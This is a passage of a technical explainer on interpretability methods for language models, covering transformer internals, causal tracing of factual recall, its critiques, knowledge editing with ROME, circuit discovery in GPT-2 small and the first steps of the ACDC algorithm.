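# Causal Tracing, Circuit Discovery and Neuron-Level Analysis of Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models: How They Work and What They Cost

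## Background: the parts of a language model and what it means for one to be responsible

Causal tracing and circuit discovery are methods for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given answer. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its output. In both, a researcher changes numbers inside the model while it runs and measures how the answer changes. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt and restores one internal value at a time. Circuit discovery searches for a small connected set of parts that can produce the behaviour on its own. Other methods score individual neurons, and even a modest model has hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers have used such methods to study how models recall facts and how they answer questions that take more than one step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

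What these methods can establish depends on how the model's parts combine and on the criterion for calling one part responsible for an answer when thousands of others also contribute.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, the system picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

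Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each position can use earlier positions but not later ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples of this design, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, is far smaller than today's leading systems, but researchers can inspect its weights, and its layout is typical enough to serve as an example.

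The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, its embedding. In Llama-7B this is a list of 4,096 numbers, according to a user's copy of the model's settings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Then 32 blocks update the vectors in turn. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which some authors call a feed-forward network. Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one:

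vector after the block = vector before the block + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which after the last block equals the token's embedding plus everything the 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs have added at that position. The stream does no processing itself. It is a shared channel, so whatever block 3 adds is still available to block 20 unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it.

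The equation leaves out normalisation, in which each layer roughly rescales the stream before using it. Elhage and colleagues and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, drop this step from their formulas because most of it folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor for a given input. This simplification is fair when describing a run but a little less safe when interfering with one, since changing the stream also changes the scaling factor.

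### Attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in Llama-7B, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs. A head at position *i* first computes a weight for position *i* and for every position before it. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at *i* with a "key" vector at each of those positions, and they add up to 1. The head then takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from the streams at those positions and adds the result to the stream at *i*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as

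head output at *i* = Σ over *j* ≤ *i* of *a*(*i*,*j*) · *x*(*j*) · *W*

where *a*(*i*,*j*) is the weight on position *j*, *x*(*j*) is the stream there, and *W* is a matrix that training has fixed. The weights determine where information comes from, and *W* determines what the head extracts and in what form it arrives. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the two are separable.

Only attention moves information between positions. Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model predicts the next token from the position of the last token, "is", whose embedding contains no information about Dallas. The answer can therefore depend on the city only if at least one attention head moves information forward from the position of "Dallas".

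### MLP blocks and neurons

An MLP block works on one position at a time and applies the same computation at each. It multiplies the stream by a first matrix, which in Llama-7B produces 11,008 numbers, passes these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 4,096 numbers. Multiplying by the second matrix is the same as taking a weighted sum of its columns, so the output splits exactly into 11,008 terms:

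MLP(*x*) = *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*₁₁₀₀₈*w*₁₁₀₀₈, with *n*ₖ = σ(*v*ₖ · *x*)

Here σ is the nonlinear function, and each term belongs to one neuron. The input weights *v*ₖ determine which patterns in the stream make the neuron active. The activation *n*ₖ is a number that changes with the input, and it sets how much of the output vector *w*ₖ the neuron adds. The output vector itself is the same for every input. Geva and colleagues compared this to a memory, with the input weights as keys and the output vectors as values.

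The formula for *n*ₖ follows *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) and simplifies Llama slightly. Llama differs from the original transformer in several ways, including its use of a function called SwiGLU (*MediaGPT*, 2023). With SwiGLU, the activation is the product of two numbers, each computed with its own set of input weights, and only one of them passes through the nonlinear function. The sum over neurons is unchanged, but the activation can now be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. One neuron can therefore add a multiple of its output vector to the stream on some inputs and subtract it on others.

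A single coordinate of this hidden layer, called a neuron, is worth studying because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behavior. The nonlinear function rules out such a rotation in the hidden layer. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful on their own, though many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity.

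Yu and Ananiadou extend the term "neuron" to attention. Each head in Llama-7B computes 128 numbers, each of which multiplies a fixed output vector, and they call these attention neurons. "Neuron" alone usually means an MLP neuron.

### How many parts there are

Yu and Ananiadou give Llama-7B 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 11,008 MLP neurons per layer. The totals follow by multiplication.

| Unit in Llama-7B | Per block | Whole model |
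|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 1 | 32 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 1,024 |
| Attention neurons | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| MLP neurons | 11,008 | 352,256 |

There are 344 MLP neurons for every attention head. Larger models have more layers, heads and neurons. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 65-billion-parameter Llama with 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in all.

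These totals also count each unit once, although it runs at every position in the prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same neuron at two positions as two separate nodes. This makes sense because a neuron may be decisive at "Dallas" and inactive at "the". Counted this way, Llama-7B has more than 3.5 million MLP neurons to consider for a ten-token prompt.

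### Logits and the vocabulary projection

The model turns the final stream into a prediction by multiplying it by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-7B's vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The multiplication is linear and the stream is a sum, so once the scaling factor is fixed, the logit of "Austin" is also a sum, with one contribution from each head, each MLP neuron and the original embedding. Probabilities do not add up in this way, as Yu and Ananiadou illustrate with a vocabulary of four tokens. If the stream so far gives logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the fourth token has a probability of 0.64. A neuron that adds 1, 1, 1 and 3 to these logits raises that probability to 0.93. A neuron that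 adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 adds twice as much to the first token's logit as one that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1, but both lead to the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. This is one reason many experiments measure the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one.

Any vector of 4,096 numbers can be multiplied by the unembedding matrix, including vectors from the middle of the model. This projects the vector onto the vocabulary, ranking tokens by how strongly the vector would promote them if it went straight to the output. Researchers do this with the stream after an intermediate block, a technique known as the logit lens, and with the output vectors of single neurons. If "Texas" ranks high after a middle block on the Dallas prompt, that suggests the model has already computed which state Dallas is in.

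Projection onto the vocabulary gives only suggestive evidence of what a component does. Barez and colleagues point out that middle layers may encode information in a different format from the one the output layer expects, so a projection can miss it. A projection can also find a token that plays no part in the rest of the computation. A neuron in an early block may have most of its influence through later heads and MLPs that use its output, and a direct projection doesn't capture that influence.

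### Correlation and cause

The same difference separates all methods that examine activations from those that change them. A common example of the first kind is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A probe might recover "Texas" from the stream at layer 15 with near-perfect accuracy, which shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it. The information could be left over from earlier processing, or the probe could be relying on something that only correlates with Texas in the training examples.

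A causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise: if this unit had taken a different value, the answer would have changed. Testing it requires an intervention. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a unit *S* on an input *x* is

effect of *S* = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with *S* set to a reference value)

where *M* is a single number that summarises the output, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Springfield". Everything downstream of *S* recomputes in response to the change.

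Whether a unit counts as responsible depends on the reference value that replaces its own. This can be zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or its value on another prompt. Suppose a head contributes the information that the answer should be a state capital. Setting the head to zero may make the answer wrong. Replacing its value with the one from the same question about Chicago instead of Dallas may have no effect, since that question also calls for a state capital. Both results are valid, because zeroing tests whether the head contributes to answering the question, while the replacement tests whether it contributes to telling Dallas from Chicago.

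### Sufficient, necessary, or both

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that unit is active. In a network with backup units, a unit can easily be sufficient without being necessary, because a backup can produce the behaviour after the unit is removed.

In a hypothetical model, head A adds 3 to the logit gap in favour of "Austin", and a later head B adds 3 only when A's contribution is missing. The gap is 3 in a normal run. Removing A leaves it at 3 because B then adds 3, and removing B leaves it at 3 because B was adding nothing. Removing both reduces it to 0. Either head is sufficient without the other, so neither is necessary. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time would conclude that neither does anything. Such backups are a real concern, and Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged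 performance after a removal does not show that the removed information was unused.

In a chain of steps, by contrast, if one set of neurons maps Dallas to Texas, another maps Texas to Austin, and neither has a backup, then both sets are necessary and neither is sufficient. Multi-step reasoning can combine the two patterns, with a redundant first step feeding a second step that has no backup.

In practice, necessity and sufficiency come in degrees. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of performance lost when the unit is removed, and sufficiency as the fraction that remains when everything else is replaced. They also describe a second test of sufficiency, which starts from a run on a corrupted input, restores only the unit's original value and checks whether the answer returns. This test is more lenient in one respect, because later layers can still process the restored value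 as usual. A unit that passes is therefore sufficient only given a functioning model after it. Causal tracing is a test of this kind, so a strong result does not imply that removing the same unit would harm performance.

A unit may be necessary for a behaviour without being responsible for it in any interesting sense. Some parts may be needed to produce any coherent text, and removing them would spoil the Dallas answer along with all the others. Barez and colleagues therefore add specificity, meaning the effect on the behaviour in question compared with the effect on other behaviours.

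### Silent and written reasoning

The Dallas question is a two-hop query because it needs two facts in sequence: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. When the model answers with "Austin" as the next token, it computes the answer in one forward pass. "Texas", the bridge entity, never appears in the text. If the model uses it, it is represented only as a pattern of activations, so finding it requires examining those activations.

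The architecture constrains this silent reasoning. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier blocks to later ones, so the model must arrive at Texas early enough to leave some blocks for finding its capital. A correct answer does not prove that the model took this route, because Dallas and Austin often occur together in text and the model could have learned a direct association that skips the state. To distinguish the two, researchers need to intervene on the intermediate step. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, on a task that goes from a city to its state to the state's capital. They report that small sets of neurons encode steps such as getting from a city to its state, and that changing the activations of these neurons changes the answer.

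In written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes something like "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is" before giving the answer. One forward pass outputs "Texas", which becomes part of the input to the next, where attention heads can use it directly. The model also runs through all its blocks again for each new token, so the reasoning steps no longer have to fit within the model's depth.

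This changes the problem of tracing causes, because the intermediate step is visible but the computation now extends over many passes, each of which does work that the text doesn't show. Barez and colleagues note that most current circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens remains hard to analyse. A visible step also may not be a cause of the answer, since the model may have computed "Austin" before it wrote "Texas". One can test this by changing "Texas" to "Illinois" and letting the model continue. If it still answers "Austin", the written step was not necessary for the answer.

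## Causal tracing: corrupt the input, restore one activation, measure the answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a language model recalls a fact. They corrupted each prompt by adding noise to the name of its subject, then restored one activation at a time to see whether the right answer returned. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes the method as a central framework for interpretability and knowledge editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it answers a factual question differently.

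Causal tracing is based on causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, and a mediation analysis estimates how much of the benefit comes from the lower blood pressure. Meng and colleagues took the framework from Judea Pearl and followed Vig and colleagues, who had applied it to gender bias in language models in 2020. In causal tracing, the cause is the subject's name, the outcome is the probability of the right answer, and the intermediate variable is an activation between the two.

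### The three runs

One prompt in the 2022 paper is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the right answer is "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes this prompt normally, and the researcher saves the residual stream at every token position after every block.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The words "is in downtown" stay intact and still indicate that the answer should be a city, but the model has lost much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, so it will probably give a wrong answer.

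The corrupted-with-restoration run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one position and one layer, the researcher overwrites the residual stream with the value saved from the clean run, and the model computes everything downstream from one clean vector and many corrupted ones. Researchers repeat this for every position and layer, which takes one more run each time, and usually draw the resulting grid as a heat map.

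Two differences summarise the runs:

total effect = P(answer in the clean run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.50 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after the researcher restores the stream at the last token of "Space Needle" in layer 15. The total effect is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and the indirect effect of that vector is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Restoring the vector therefore recovers two-thirds of the probability lost to the noise. Several later studies report this fraction instead of the raw difference because the total effect varies widely between models.

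The indirect effects of different places don't add up to the total effect. Each block adds to the stream it receives, so if the stream carries the fact after layer 15, it usually still carries it after layer 16, and the same information contributes to both indirect effects. The model computes its prediction from the last token's vector at the last layer alone, so the indirect effect there always equals the total effect, and a bright spot in that corner of the map is expected.

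### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly and corrupted each one ten times, with fresh noise each time. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

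Their map has two bright regions. The late site is at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, where a strong effect is unsurprising. The early site is at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues present it as a new discovery. The average indirect effect there peaks at 8.7 points in layer 15 (counting from 0), so restoring a single vector several words before the answer recovers nearly half of the total effect. The position makes sense because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of "Space Needle" is the first place where the whole name is available.

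The size of the peak is a little uncertain. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues report that restoring layer 15 raises the average probability to 15.0%, which would be a gain of about 6.5 points. The most effective layer must also differ between facts, because when they chose it separately for each prompt, the restored probability at the last subject token averaged 19.5%, a gain of 11 points.

Restoring the residual stream shows where information is present but not which layers put it there, so Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, which is consistent with attention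 copying the recalled information forward.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether a clean vector restored in an early layer helps because attention carries it straight to the end of the prompt or because later MLPs at the same position process it first. They recorded what the MLPs at that position had added in the corrupted run, froze their outputs at those values, and restored the clean vector again. Attention could still use the vector, but the MLPs could not respond to it. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention layers instead produced no such change. This is what one would expect if the middle MLPs recall the fact, since a clean vector restored below them would still need their processing, while one restored above them would already contain what they added.

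From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs, at the last token of the subject, take in a representation of the subject and output properties that the model memorised in training. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. The maps looked similar in models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers had a more visible effect in two of the larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

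### Noise, counterfactual inputs and the metric

An indirect effect depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and scores the answer. Meng and colleagues varied the noise and found much the same map when they also corrupted tokens after the subject, or when they matched the noise to the spread of real embeddings. Noise of only one standard deviation did too little damage to trace anything. These tests all used noise, so they don't show whether another kind of corruption would give the same map.

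Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the input with using a counterfactual input. For the counterfactual, they replaced "The Eiffel Tower is in" with a prompt of the same length, such as "The Colosseum is in", and restored activations from the original. They tested both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16. With counterfactual inputs, the peak hardly stood out and was two to five times lower across the window sizes they tried.

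Part of this gap may reflect what each corruption removes. The Colosseum, like the Eiffel Tower, is a European landmark, so the counterfactual prompt preserves everything the two landmarks have in common, and a restored activation has to supply only the difference between Paris and Rome. Noise also removes the shared information.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also pushes the model into states unlike anything in its training. Their evidence comes from a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some late attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on normal prompts they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads that normally directs their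 attention recovered the whole logit difference under a counterfactual input, but only about half of it under noise. Noise can make an activation look less important than it is by also disturbing the parts of the model that would normally use it.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the peaks found with noise aren't real. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, counterfactual inputs gave a sharper peak than noise did.

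The choice of metric also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects of MLPs at the last subject token by the effects of those at the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the last token matters more.

| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual input | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the input is corrupted with noise and the effect is scored by logit difference, the last subject token appears less important than the middle subject tokens. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the 2022 study's choice to score by probability.

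Probability is also limited as a score because it cannot fall below zero. In the "John and Mary" task, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 after the corruption, so restoring a component that works against the right answer could lower it by at most 0.03. As a result, one attention head known to suppress the right name showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend using counterfactual inputs wherever matching prompts exist, and the logit difference as the default score.

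They also questioned restoring several layers together. In GPT-2 XL, restoring windows of three, five and ten MLPs gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers in a window may jointly compute something that none of them can compute alone, or restoring them together may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. Either way, the 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues measured are the joint effect of ten MLPs and shouldn't be attributed to the layer at the centre of the window in particular.

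### Editing as a test of the location

If middle-layer MLPs store facts, editing one should change a fact the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. This matrix, *W*, turns a vector of neuron activations, the key, into an output vector, the value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to answer "Paris".

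The key *k* is the average of the neuron activations at the last subject token, taken over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. To find the value *v*, an optimiser searches for the MLP output that makes "Paris" most likely, with a penalty if the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" changes. One update then inserts the pair:

*W*new = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

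Multiplying *W*new by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises which keys occur in ordinary text. Including it keeps the change to other stored associations small. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column vector times one row vector.

On 10,000 facts from a standard editing benchmark, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, and 88.1% of the time when they rephrased the question. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% and 82.1% on the same two measures. After ROME edits, accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%, though they warn that the benchmark is not sensitive to such damage. They interpret ROME's success as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

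Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) challenged that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing finds where a fact is stored, a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 should be easier to edit there than one that traces elsewhere. They tested this on 652 facts in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods usually change. In layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

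ROME's average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and other measures of success, such as whether an edit carries over to paraphrases. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, for which knowing the location ought to help. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. Its best result came in an artificial task that resembles tracing itself, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer from a noised subject.

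Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing measures where information is carried during a run, which may differ from where changing the weights has the most effect. An edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They also note that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, so on this evidence tracing was a better guide to token position than to layer.

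This reply defends the tracing map but removes one piece of evidence for it. If an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success in a middle MLP is weak evidence that the fact was originally stored there. The conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact raises the same problem.

### Redundant components and self-repair

Another objection is that other components can compensate for a disrupted one. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) cites two earlier findings of compensation. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which perform a function only after the heads that normally perform it are disrupted. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, in which disabling one component makes redundant ones more active, partly compensating for the loss. In the earlier example, head B made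 up for the loss of head A's contribution of 3 to the logit gap, so removing A alone left the gap unchanged and made A look unimportant.

Causal tracing is less prone to this error because it restores activations instead of removing them. Suppose noise on the subject keeps both heads from getting the information they need, and the gap falls to 0. Restoring A's clean output brings the gap back to 3, so tracing finds A. It can't find B, because B's clean output was zero.

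Hochman and colleagues measured how redundant factual recall is. Using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for the layers that must process a name before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could hold the representation of "Angela Merkel" fixed and still get "German". This layer came early, at 4.6 on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3. They then searched for a minimal set of layers leading up to that point. The name passed only through the chosen layers, while the skipped ones received activations from the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

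The sets contained several layers, and 33.1% of those in Llama and 78.6% of those in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues continued the search into deeper layers, they found a different set that also produced the answer in 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen3. With all earlier layers set to the Bill Gates values, restoring a single vector, the finished representation of the name, recovered the answer in only 55.5% of cases in Llama and 44.0% in Qwen3. In the other cases, later tokens also needed information from intermediate stages.

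On this account a fact is not confined to a single layer, which may explain why editing and tracing give conflicting results. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step that recall requires, wherever the knowledge is stored. They leave open whether the model uses the deeper routes in a normal run. The routes work when an experimenter forces information through them, but they could be unused leftovers from training.

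### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Early work on causal tracing used dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLPs. Many newer models use a mixture of experts. Each MLP block contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Restoring the block's output therefore restores the combined contribution of all the selected experts.

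Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, examined the blocks of two models and the experts inside them. They added noise to the subject, restored block outputs at the last token of the prompt, and measured the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and a separate 128 to test the choice.

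Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Restoring a whole block worked best at layer 44 of 48, where it raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. One expert accounted for 0.46 of this, or 51.4%, and did better than the other active experts in that layer. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact had no positive effect, so the result was not due to a general boost. But restoring this expert never made the right answer the top prediction. In Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, the selected expert did worse than the other active one. Restoring both experts chosen by the router did beat restoring random pairs, by 0.30 on average.

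A block's strong effect may therefore come from one expert or from a combination of experts, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues restored activations only at the last token, so their results provide no evidence about the early site at the subject, where Meng and colleagues placed the recall.

Two other studies examine that site in masked diffusion models. These models start with an answer made of mask tokens and fill it in over several steps, with attention running in both directions. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used the 2022 study's noise procedure to compare two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with left-to-right models of matching size. All four models had an early site in the MLPs at the last subject token and a late site, dominated by attention, where the answer appears.

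The early peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model recalled with equal confidence. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced site, as Hase and colleagues would predict. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them out. Edits to one-token answers worked about as well as in left-to-right models. Edits to longer answers worked much worse, because they had been fitted to a fully masked answer and the model then had to complete half-filled ones. Adding half-filled answers to the optimisation fixed most of this problem.

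In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) replaced the noise with the model's mask token. This avoids the problem Zhang and Nanda raised, because the mask token appears constantly in training. When they restored ten layers at a time in LLaDA-8B, they found two peaks at the subject, in layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. The later peak disappeared when they restored one layer at a time, and they attribute that peak to the ten-layer window adding up many small effects.

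Guo and colleagues confirmed this by restoring one group of layers while blocking the other, that is, holding it at its corrupted values. Restoring the early layers recovered 95% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but only 2% when the late layers were blocked. Restoring the late layers recovered the whole gap whether or not the early ones were blocked, because the restored representation already contained the fact. They conclude that the early layers look the fact up and the late layers pass it on, a distinction that an ordinary heat map would miss because it would show a large effect for both groups.

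Within the early group, only the first attention layer had a large effect by itself, recovering 24% of the gap. No single MLP recovered more than about 3%, but MLPs 1 to 8 together recovered 78%, and adding the first attention layer raised this to 94%. When Guo and colleagues allowed the subject's tokens to attend only to the words that express the relation, such as "is located in", the first attention layer kept 84% of its effect. So in a diffusion model, the early MLPs respond to the subject and the question together. A left-to-right model cannot do this when the relation comes after the subject, because the subject's position has no access to later words. It has to select the right property at a later position.

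## Building a circuit and testing whether it explains the behaviour

A causal-tracing map shows where restoring an activation brings back the right answer, but it doesn't show how those places connect, which an account of the mechanism has to include. The map for GPT-2 XL would look much the same whether attention copied the fact directly from the subject to the end of the prompt, as Meng and colleagues proposed, or several components passed it along and changed it on the way.

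A circuit represents them as edges. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's input has a separate term for every earlier component:

input to *v* = embedding + Σ over earlier components *u* of the output of *u*

The edge from *u* to *v* stands for one term of this sum. To ablate the edge, a researcher replaces *u*'s term in the input to *v* without changing *u*'s contribution to any other component. The equation also gives each component a direct edge to every later one, however many layers lie between them. The full graph is therefore dense, and the task is to find the few edges that matter for one behaviour.

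### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a circuit by hand in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Zhang and Nanda later used the same task to study noise. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

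To trace edges, they introduced path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output everywhere, so the measured effect includes every route by which that head influences the answer. Path patching changes what one head, the sender, contributes to one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, or the query, key or value input of some later heads. The method uses the original prompt and a counterpart with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats:

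1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its value from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver would now take in.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

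The fall in the logit difference measures how much the path matters. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route through them, but a route through MLPs still counts as direct.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large direct effect on the logits, and they attended mostly to "Mary". When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers, then searched for the heads that determine where name movers attend, and for the heads that feed those. The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven groups.

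| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | Mark the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
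| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The edges also made it possible to ask what the groups pass to one another. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) could transmit the repeated name itself or the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed only the name, only the position, or both. The results fitted a simple sum:

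logit difference ≈ 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when it points to the wrong name, and the name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. So these heads mainly transmit the position of "John", which a map of important places could not have shown.

The circuit also led to a falsifiable prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

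The explanation covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout and found that the model could not do the task when they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer. They also could not explain how the S-inhibition heads come to attend to the second "John".

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

This kind of search takes a researcher many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It works as follows:

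1. Choose the graph. For GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues used the MLPs and the attention heads, with each head's query, key and value as separate nodes. This gives 32,923 edges.
2. Choose a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour and a corrupted counterpart for each. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activations. The candidate circuit *H* starts as the whole graph *G*.
3. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, consider its incoming edges one at a time, beginning with those from the latest layers.
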